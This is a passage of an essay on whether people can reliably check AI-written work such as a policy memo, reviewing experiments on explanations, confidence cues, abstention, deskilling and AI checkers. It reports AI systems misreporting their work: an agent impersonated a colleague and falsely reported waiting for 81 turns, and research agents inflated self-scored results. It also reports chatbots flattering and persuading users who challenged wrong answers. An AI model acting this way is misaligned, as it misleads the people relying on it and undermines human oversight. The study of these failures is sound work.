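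A general disclosure might even make its author less careful. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of jars of coins, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Using AI isn't the same as having a conflict of interest, but an analyst who adds a line about AI to a memo could likewise feel that checking is now the reader's job.

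A more specific statement would avoid much of this. The analyst could write that an AI system drafted the memo, that they had confirmed the boarding and cost figures against the operator's records, and that nobody had yet checked the comparison with the other city. The councillors would then know which part to ask about, and the analyst would have signed three statements that someone else can test.

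## How the AI system's behaviour helps or hinders the person checking

Two AI systems could give the tram analyst the same 100 claims, with the same ten errors, but leave very different amounts of checking to do. One might present every figure in smooth, confident prose, while the other might link each figure to a row in a table, leave a blank where it found no source, and point out that two reports disagree. The fifth premise of the argument for relying on people is that the system's behaviour doesn't defeat their efforts to check.

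A feature of the output can make right and wrong claims look more different from each other, which raises d′, or it can make all claims look better or worse, which changes only how many the analyst accepts. Fluency seems mostly to make all claims look better. In the BCG experiment described earlier, graders gave recommendations written with GPT-4 higher marks for coherence even when the recommendations were wrong. Claude's users also question finished documents less than they question ordinary replies.

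### Explanations and sources

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence that a system could put next to a claim. They had 162 people judge 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the people could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw an AI model's explanation but not the article.

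| Aid | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full article** | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | −0.3 | 46 seconds |
| **Retrieved passages** | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | −0.1 | 33 seconds |
| **AI explanation** | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | −1.2 | 25 seconds |

(The first four columns of figures are estimates from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rates. The times cover correct judgements only.)

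People given the AI explanation caught half as many errors as people given the retrieved passages, yet d′, which measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups. The explanation made people far less sceptical. They also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, and they were as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

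A company that measured only overall accuracy could easily miss this. The three groups judged 86%, 83% and 81% of the answers correctly, differences that could be due to chance, and the AI explanation was the fastest aid.

The experiment may underestimate how much explanations can help. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes concluded that the answer was wrong anyway. Participants therefore mistook one-sided arguments for impartial checks. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped them more. However, a chatbot that explains its own answer is also defending something it has already said.

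The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with the AI explanation. Many of the claims in a policy memo are lists or summaries.

Explanations seem to do less harm when the evidence is also on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third neither. Overall, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart was about the same in every group (d′ of about 1.0).

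Participants who had an explanation read less. Between 55% and 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Reading less didn't measurably hurt their performance, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents. But each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed a small loss. Warren and colleagues note that people in earlier studies followed links to outside websites only 10% to 28% of the time. More people will probably read a source shown next to the claim than one cited in a footnote.

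In one recent experiment, explanations did improve discernment. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Each came with an answer from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six questions and wrong on four. There were 20 people in each group:

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Questions right |
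|---|---|---|---|
| **AI answer only** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **Answer and probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| **Answer and expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **Answer and AI explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given the AI explanation accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. A general rise in trust can't explain both. They were the only group to beat the 60% anyone could have scored by accepting every answer. Even so, they failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, and the groups were small, so the true rates could be quite different.

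Explanations didn't help in the same way when the researchers gave 100 other people visual puzzles. Those who read an AI explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. (This difference could be chance, and the two groups saw answers from different models.)

The results may differ because readers had different material to compare the explanation with. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. In the study by Irons and colleagues, readers saw the explanation instead of the article. A written description of a visual pattern is also hard to match to the picture. Nobody has tested this idea directly, but if it is right, an explanation could help the tram analyst judge whether the claim about the other city follows. It wouldn't help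 with the boarding count unless it led the analyst to the operator's statistics.

Retrieved passages also have a weakness, because the source itself may be wrong. Irons and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the article. If the memo took its wrong figure of 31,000 boardings from a consultant's old report, the retrieved passage would be the line containing that figure. The analyst would see that the two match and approve the error.

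### Agreement and stated confidence

People also look for signs that an answer is reliable, and they respond to these signs even when the signs carry no information. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria in an experiment whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment. Some people also saw the other two, and some saw written explanations.

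The combined assessment was right 75% of the time. People who saw only this assessment accepted 67.8% of the right assessments and rejected 43.8% of the wrong ones. When people saw all three assessments and the explanations, they accepted 77.4% of the right ones but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right assessments from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed, at 0.3 and 0.4. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right, but it stayed below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every assessment.

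The extra assessments had an effect only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, people who could see the agreement rejected 25% of the wrong assessments, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Disagreement might be a useful warning in a real system, but showing participants a conflict didn't change their decisions.

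Several assessments from one AI model don't give the analyst several independent opinions, just as the memo's figures, which all depend on one false boarding count, don't independently support each other.

A system's stated confidence also affects whether people rely on its answers. In the fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the system was wrong as often when its stated certainty was high as when it was low. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. This was reasonable, because a certainty score should normally indicate how likely a verdict is to be right. The result shows that a badly calibrated score can lead people to accept errors as easily as a well-calibrated one can help them avoid errors.

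A score that tracks errors can help, as the accuracy ratings helped the AI-trained physicians described earlier. But it is hard for developers to produce ratings that reliable.

Simple warnings give people even less information for checking an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested some of these warnings with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One version of the advice added a reminder to verify the information, and another highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. On the LSAT questions, highlighting helped people resist wrong advice, but they also tended to follow less of the right advice.

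The plain reminder did better on those questions, reducing both kinds of mistake. But it didn't improve reliance on the AI in the jar task, and a result from two LSAT questions is a weak basis for policy. Bo and colleagues also expect that people would learn to ignore the reminder if they saw it every day, and most chatbots already carry one.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Researchers have also tried changing when people see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a method they called cognitive forcing. Some participants had to decide for themselves before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's suggestions did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies that sell AI products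 a reason not to use them.

Later work has been less encouraging about discernment. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research as showing that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. One of the aids Bo and colleagues tested was a milder version, in which GPT-4o gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it pointed to. People resisted wrong advice more often on both tasks but took considerably longer. On the jar task, they also ignored more of the good advice by one measure.

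A small study by Cohen and colleagues may help explain why. In it, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although they could see on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The more confident people had been in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, with each extra point on a five-point scale reducing the odds by about 42%.

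Thinking through a question before seeing the AI's answer gives people a position to defend, which protects them from the AI's mistakes if the position is sound but makes their own mistakes harder to correct if it isn't. The tram analyst's list of what an extension needs largely avoids this problem, because a list of topics isn't a conclusion. Guessing the daily boardings in advance would be less useful, unless the analyst had a decent basis for the guess.

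### Declining to answer

A system could also leave out the claims it is least sure of, which researchers call abstention. If this works well, the analyst gets fewer wrong claims and a list of gaps to fill.

Suppose the system leaves 20 of the memo's 100 figures blank. If six of the ten errors would have been among those 20, only 5% of the remaining figures are wrong instead of 10%. If the system chooses the blanks at random, the analyst still sees 20 blanks, but on average they replace only two errors and 10% of the remaining figures are wrong.

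Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to such a system. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. For one group the AI advised every time. For the other it responded to two of the middle decisions with "No advice available", after instructions explaining that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of advice:

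| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **People who rated their financial skill highly** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention by the AI made self-rated experts more willing to take its advice, and the effect on them differed reliably from the effect on everyone else. The researchers attribute this to a lighter mental load, arguing that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling the AI's view with their own. The instructions could also be responsible, since people who read that a system gives advice only when it has something useful to add have reason to take that advice more seriously. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same group read the instructions and saw the AI abstain.

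All of the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether abstention affects discernment. The researchers also chose the blanks at random, so the blanks contained no information about the quality of the advice, but the experts still became more receptive. If a system abstained badly, the analyst might take the 20 blanks as a sign that it abstains when it is likely to be wrong, and check the other 80 claims less carefully.

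### What happens when someone challenges the answer

Questioning the chatbot is a natural response to a doubtful claim, but the reply is useful only if it depends on whether the claim is right. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index counts this questioning as discernment, and the company advises users to push back.

Randazzo and colleagues studied this among BCG consultants who used GPT-4 on what appears to be the same clothing-company case as in the experiment on training. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for MIT Sloan, that GPT-4 often responded to a challenge with more persuasion. At first it added statistics and other material supporting its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised that it was being thorough, but didn't change its conclusion. When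 questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user.

Walsh gives the number of consultants in the study as 72, but the abstract of Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives it as 244. Perhaps 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, fairly objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023. He also says the case may not have a correct answer, but its designers built one in. His third objection, that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it, seems partly right, because a consultant who asks for a justification should expect one. It doesn't explain the flattery, though. A larger gap in the evidence is that a count of persuasive tactics doesn't show how many consultants changed their minds because of them.

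Models can also give in too easily. In an experiment reported in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers let GPT-4o make a correct clinical decision and then repeated the same objection for ten turns. Disagreement alone made the model abandon 22.7% of its correct decisions, usually for about one turn. Proposing a specific wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but the changes lasted longer and left the lowest final accuracy, 84.1%. An analyst who asks "isn't it more like 28,000?" may therefore get that figure back even if it is wrong, and the error may stay in the memo.

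An analyst who challenges a model's claim may learn little about whether it is right. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 10% of a model's claims are wrong, and that when challenged it backs down on 40% of its wrong claims and 23% of its right ones. If it backs down, the chance that the claim was wrong rises from 10% to 16%. If it stands firm, the chance falls to 8%. A long, well-argued defence may feel like much stronger evidence than that.

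The researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking facts outside the chat, which avoids the problem. Asking for something checkable is also safer than asking "are you sure?" An analyst who asks which table the boarding count comes from can then read that table. The researchers also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that look for faults in the first system's work. These might help, but an analyst who reads only the judge's conclusion would be in much the same position as the people who relied on AI explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues.

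### Writing answers so that their errors show

Most of these aids add something to a claim without changing it. A more ambitious idea is to write the answer so that a mistake in it is easier to see. For example, the memo could state that the line carries 31,000 passengers a day according to a consultant's 2019 forecast, and that the operator publishes its own counts. The figure would still be wrong, but the analyst would know to check it against those counts.

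Zhu and colleagues call this quality error verifiability. To measure it, they ask a rater to judge whether an answer is right, first from the answer alone and then with the model's justification. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted, wrong answers that the rater rejected, right answers that the rater accepted, and right answers that the rater rejected. For each group, they calculate the share that raters judge correctly once they have the justification. The score is the average of the four shares:

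v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A rater who accepts every answer gets 0 for both groups of wrong answers and 1 for both groups of right ones, so v is 0.5, the same as for guessing. Like d′, v gives no credit for merely trusting or doubting the answers. It also gives the hard cases, where the answer alone misled the rater, the same weight as the easy ones.

The raters were mostly other AI models. To test whether the models could stand in for people, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, so the justifications didn't help people who could already do the maths. Agreement between AI and human raters was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main results are therefore only indirect evidence about people.

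With that caution, improving models didn't make their errors easier to see. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through training, including a stage called preference optimisation, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. For one of them, Tulu 3.1, that stage made errors on school maths problems harder to spot. Among wrong answers that had fooled raters at first, the share they recognised as wrong after seeing the justification fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suggest that this training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

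Rewriting the justifications in simpler, more formal or more structured language didn't reliably help either. Nor did making only the model's least confident answers sound uncertain. The best policy was often to hedge every answer or none, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Two methods did work, and both added information. For maths problems, a model compared the answer with several alternative attempts and rewrote the justification to mention any disagreements. This raised v by 0.02 to 0.08, from starting values of about 0.75. For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewritten justification flagged those marked as doubtful. This raised v by 0.03 to 0.09.

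These gains are modest, and the second method is limited because if a stronger model has already identified a claim as false, it would be better to correct the claim than to flag it. Flagging makes more sense when there is reason to doubt a claim but the system can't determine whether it is true, as when two reports give different boarding counts. A research agent's documents often contain such conflicts, and its memo would be easier to check if it included both figures.

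### What developers ask of their models

Developers say they want their models to support people's judgement. Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already called for honesty. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency. Under Anthropic's more detailed constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should convey no more and no less confidence than it has, influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

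Under the constitution, reliance on an AI system is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who asks for a piece of code needn't get a lesson in programming. The tram analyst would probably endorse relying on an AI system to draft the memo. They wouldn't endorse relying on it for a boarding count that it took from an old forecast, but they could object only if they knew where the figure came from.

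The flattery and reassurance that the consultants received would fail the constitution's standard. A large number of accurate statistics on one side of the question is harder to judge, because each statistic is evidence. The principle about confidence can also be hard to follow, because a model can report its confidence honestly and still mislead people if, as Zhu and colleagues found, that confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

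These documents set aims for a model's behaviour, and a developer could meet many of them without users catching any more mistakes. Developers would tell readers more if they published, with each new model, how often users catch its mistakes and how often they reject its correct claims. Readers could then tell whether a friendlier style or a new type of explanation had improved checking or only made people agree more.

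### Better systems or better users

Some researchers conclude that organisations should depend less on the user's skill. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study of the consultants, told Walsh that the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop is "compromised". A well-designed system can help everyone who uses it, including people who never took a course or have forgotten it. There is also support for this view in the study by Irons and colleagues, where untrained people caught 81% of errors with one aid and 40% with another. That difference is bigger than any produced by the courses discussed earlier.

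However, most of that difference came from how bad the worse aid was. Compared with having only the article, the retrieved passages raised the catch rate by just seven percentage points and led people to reject more correct answers. Good design may help more by not impairing people's judgement than by improving it.

Design aids also need a capable user. The participants in that study had a short article that contained every answer, whereas the tram analyst has to know that the operator publishes its own statistics and that they are more trustworthy than a consultant's forecast. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject the AI's wrong assessments. Links, probabilities and retrieved passages are attached to claims already in the memo, so they won't draw attention to the depot if the memo never mentions it.

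So premise 5 fails for many AI systems as people now use them, but a buyer can do something about it. The transport department could require a memo-writing system to link every figure to the exact table or page, show conflicting sources side by side, leave a blank where it found nothing, and list the questions it didn't look into. That list might include the depot, but someone who knows trams would still have to read it and notice what was missing.

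The department can test these features with the ten memos on older tram projects. Some analysts would get a version with the links and blanks, and others would get plain prose with the same errors. If the first group catches more errors without rejecting many more correct claims, the features are worth paying for. If it just accepts more claims, whether right or wrong, the features have only made the memo more persuasive.

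## Whether human checking keeps working as AI improves

Suppose next year's memo-writing system gets only one claim in 200 wrong, an average of one error in every two memos. That is good for the city. But Premise 6 is that the analyst's checking keeps working as AI improves, and this may not hold, because errors become rarer, the work behind each memo becomes longer, and analysts get less practice doing that work themselves.

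### When errors become rare

In the earlier example, with a 10% error rate, an even chance of finding the error and a loss of £2,000, a check was worth £100 and cost £20. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the same check is worth

0.005 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £5

and the city loses £15 every time the analyst makes it. Looking up a claim at random now pays only if an error in it would cost more than £8,000, up from £400. An analyst who stops checking ordinary figures at that point isn't being lazy.

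Checking the claims that look odd holds up better, at least for someone with good judgement. Here is what a check on a suspicious claim is worth to the three analysts from the section on discernment, if each looks up only the claims they would otherwise reject:

| Analyst | Suspicious claims that are wrong, old system | Value of a check | Suspicious claims that are wrong, new system | Value of a check |
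|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 36% | £357 | 2.5% | £25 |
| **B** (as discerning as A, more sceptical) | 22% | £224 | 1.3% | £13 |
| **C** (more discerning) | 47% | £471 | 3.9% | £39 |

B's scepticism was useful when one claim in ten was wrong, but it now does more harm than good. C's suspicions are still worth following up, but C has to check about 26 odd-looking claims to find one that is wrong, and may well give up before then.

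The table also assumes that people stay as alert as before, but they probably don't. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

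In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people's sensitivity hadn't changed, but they had become more willing to answer "nothing there", or less sceptical in the terms used here. This is to some extent a sensible response to rarity, but people do it just as readily when a miss would be disastrous, and several attempts to persuade or pay them to stop failed.

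Looking at a picture for a few seconds is different from reading a memo, so the effect may not be the same size for memos. A similar effect may have occurred in the programming study, though, where participants seemed to become less alert after a single correct task.

The few errors that remain as AI improves may not all be subtle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Given several tries, these five could handle every group of related questions, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

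Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. So a leading model could write a sophisticated benefit-cost analysis of the tram line but misread a bar chart in the operator's annual report. Anyone who looked at the chart would notice the mistake, but a reader impressed by the analysis has little reason to check it.

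These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues only wrote questions around tasks that at least one model had failed. But they do show that one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good. The system may read every chart correctly when the transport department runs it once on an old memo, then misread a similar chart the next day. Running the same request several times is an easy way to find this sort of error, since the answers will sometimes disagree. It won't find a mistake that the system makes every time, such as taking the boarding count from the consultant's report.

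### When the work becomes too long to follow

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their 50% time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

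The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the length of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday work also seems to be much harder for models than test tasks are. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons at 80% success estimated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

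Even so, people are giving AI longer jobs, which have more chances for error even as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 0.5% per claim, a memo of 100 claims has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error, and a report of 1,000 claims has about a 99% chance. On tasks at its 50% horizon, a model fails half the time by definition, so someone has to identify the failures. Tests can often do this for software, but no test exists for whether a city should build a tram line.

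Few teams keep a complete record of their work, so a person's contribution to a long job is hard to study. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues kept one for *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). One scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran three experiments on tiny crystals over more than 50 active hours at an X-ray facility in New York State. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to subordinate agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. Afterwards, another AI system went through every message and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error.

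The scientist caught 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third, and agents caught the rest. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, so this is a large contribution for the effort.

Catching the errors that the scientist found often required scientific judgement or a look at the plots. In the third experiment, the scientist asked for measurements as close together as 0.01 mm. The lead agent made only a generic check, which confirmed that the setting was correct. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and an agent then found that the program wasn't applying the setting.

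In another case, the scientist saw that measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. Evidently, a person who looks at the results and knows what they should look like can still catch errors that agents reading code and logs miss.

The percentages leave out errors that nobody caught, so the scientist must have caught a smaller share of all the agents' errors. But an agent often caught an error first, and the scientist might have found some of those errors later. Luthra and colleagues studied one scientist using one system at one instrument, and an AI model did most of the classifying. Human reviewers confirmed 62% to 86% of the chains of events they sampled.

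This scientist watched the plots as they came in, but a tram analyst would usually see only the memo at the end. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by six systems of agents. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, and the failure became visible about two thirds of the run later.

An AI agent in a simulated software company was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who read only the last message would have thought Alex Turner was slow to answer.

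Reading the full record of the run seems to be the remedy. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which faults in AI-run research were much easier to find from full records and code than from the finished papers. But the record of 50 hours' work is far longer than the resulting memo, and too long for an analyst with one afternoon to read.

### When people practise less

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think the operator does it less well than a machine, and then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't stay alert for much more than half an hour when watching for something that rarely happens. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs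 more factors, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge argued that people keep a skill by using it. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may have little recent practice running it when it fails, and running it is likely to be unusually difficult then. The early automated plants worked partly because the people monitoring them had once run the process by hand. She pointed out that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

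The retired depot manager, who would notice that the memo never mentions the depot, belongs to the earlier generation and learned about depots by running one. An analyst who has only reviewed AI-written memos may know what such memos usually contain, but that knowledge doesn't help the analyst notice what they usually leave out.

Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but recent evidence that AI erodes skills is mixed. The most striking result comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that began in late 2021 to use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found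 at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

Chance would rarely produce a drop that large, but something other than lost skill may have caused it. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors lost so much skill in three months that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule it out.

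A four-week experiment on misinformation seems to offer clearer evidence. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Participants then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued with anyone who had judged wrongly. Accuracy was 21% higher with the chatbot's help. After each session, participants judged new items on their own. In week 4, their accuracy on these was 15.3% lower than at the start, and they had become worse at spotting fakes in particular.

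However, participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy there didn't change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up there too. Perhaps people were tired after the conversations, or relaxed because the chatbot had just been judging for them. Each unaided test also had only four new items per person. The experiment does show fairly well that a month of good corrections didn't teach people to spot fakes themselves, perhaps because the researchers had built the chatbot to persuade people rather than teach them.

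In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks in an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz straight afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without AI. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to find faults in AI-written code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

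How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or followed up on the code it gave them, scored 65% or more on average, while those who mostly handed the work over to it scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so keener learners may have asked more questions. The experiment also covered only one library in one sitting, and the participants who used AI might have caught up with more practice.

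This is the best of the three studies because it used random assignment, but it studied learning, so it applies more to future analysts than to current ones. These results and Bainbridge make it plausible that people who practise less become worse at checking AI. That remains an inference, since none of the three studies measured how many AI errors people caught.

### Having fewer errors to begin with

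Defenders of premise 6 can reply that none of this matters much if the errors are disappearing. Suppose the analyst checks all 100 of the old system's claims at £20 each and finds half of the ten errors. The checking costs £2,000 and the five remaining errors cost £10,000, for a total of £12,000. With the new system and no checking, the expected cost of errors is £1,000, so the city is £11,000 better off.

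Court filings with invented citations seem to have become less common, which is some evidence of this outside the arithmetic. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models.

The reply depends on people using the better system for the same work. If the department responds by letting the system draft the whole capital budget, where an average error might cost £200,000, the expected loss from 100 unchecked claims is £100,000, and checking a claim at random is worth £500. People tend to give more important work to tools that have worked well for them. AI may also be slower to improve at work that relies heavily on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring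 philosophical arguments. An error rate measured on facts and figures could therefore make the department too confident in the system's recommendation.

### Using AI to check AI

An AI checker doesn't get bored, and it can read 50 hours of records. In the X-ray experiments, agents caught most of one another's errors and some of the scientist's, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

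An AI checker could also make the analyst's own checking worthwhile again. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 claims from the new system, it would flag about 54, of which four would be wrong. The analyst could look up only those 54. Each would have about a 7% chance of being wrong, so looking it up would be worth £74 instead of £5.

Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. They judge that an independent checker reading this unused evidence would have been in a position to catch most of the errors, but nobody ran such a checker to see whether it would. They also studied only failed runs, which leaves out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered, and an AI model did the annotating.

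Having a separate checker matters a great deal. Luthra and colleagues describe two studies of AI research agents that show why. Kim and colleagues found that most agent-written papers reported results that didn't match the logs, partly because the agents were lenient in verifying their own work. Zhong and colleagues found that agents inflated their results when they could score themselves, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. Zhong's team gave the scoring to a different agent, used data the first agent hadn't seen, and had another agent audit every run.

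Separate AI checkers can still miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. But if both are copies of a model that struggles with bar charts, the second may miss almost everything the first missed, and nearly 20% of errors still get through. A checker built on the same model that wrote the analysis may also miss that model's errors. People are useful as checkers partly because they tend to make different mistakes from AI systems.

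Somebody also has to decide which of the checker's objections matter. An AI reviewer may mix fatal objections with many minor ones, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. If the analyst has to sort through 54 objections without knowing the subject, much of the benefit of the check is lost.

### Sampling, testing and setting standards

People could also check the system that writes the memos instead of checking every memo. Factories that make millions of parts do this by carefully measuring a random sample and stopping the line if too many of the sampled parts are faulty.

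Suppose the department produces 200 AI-written memos a year, containing 20,000 claims in total. Checking every claim at £20 each would cost £400,000. If the department checks 600 claims chosen at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.5% (a statistical rule of thumb divides three by the sample size). These checks have to be much better than the ordinary £20 checks, because a check that finds only half of the errors would make the error rate look half its true size. Even at £60 per claim, checking the sample would cost only £36,000.

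The department can use the sample to judge how far to trust the system, but the sample won't catch errors in memos outside it, so the analyst should still look up every figure that could ruin the project if it were wrong. If a wrong construction cost would lose the city £1 million, checking it is worth £2,500 even at an error rate of 0.5%. Checking a sample of claims also won't reveal missing ones, so someone who knows trams should occasionally read a whole memo for omissions. The department would also have to repeat the sampling whenever the developer changed the model.

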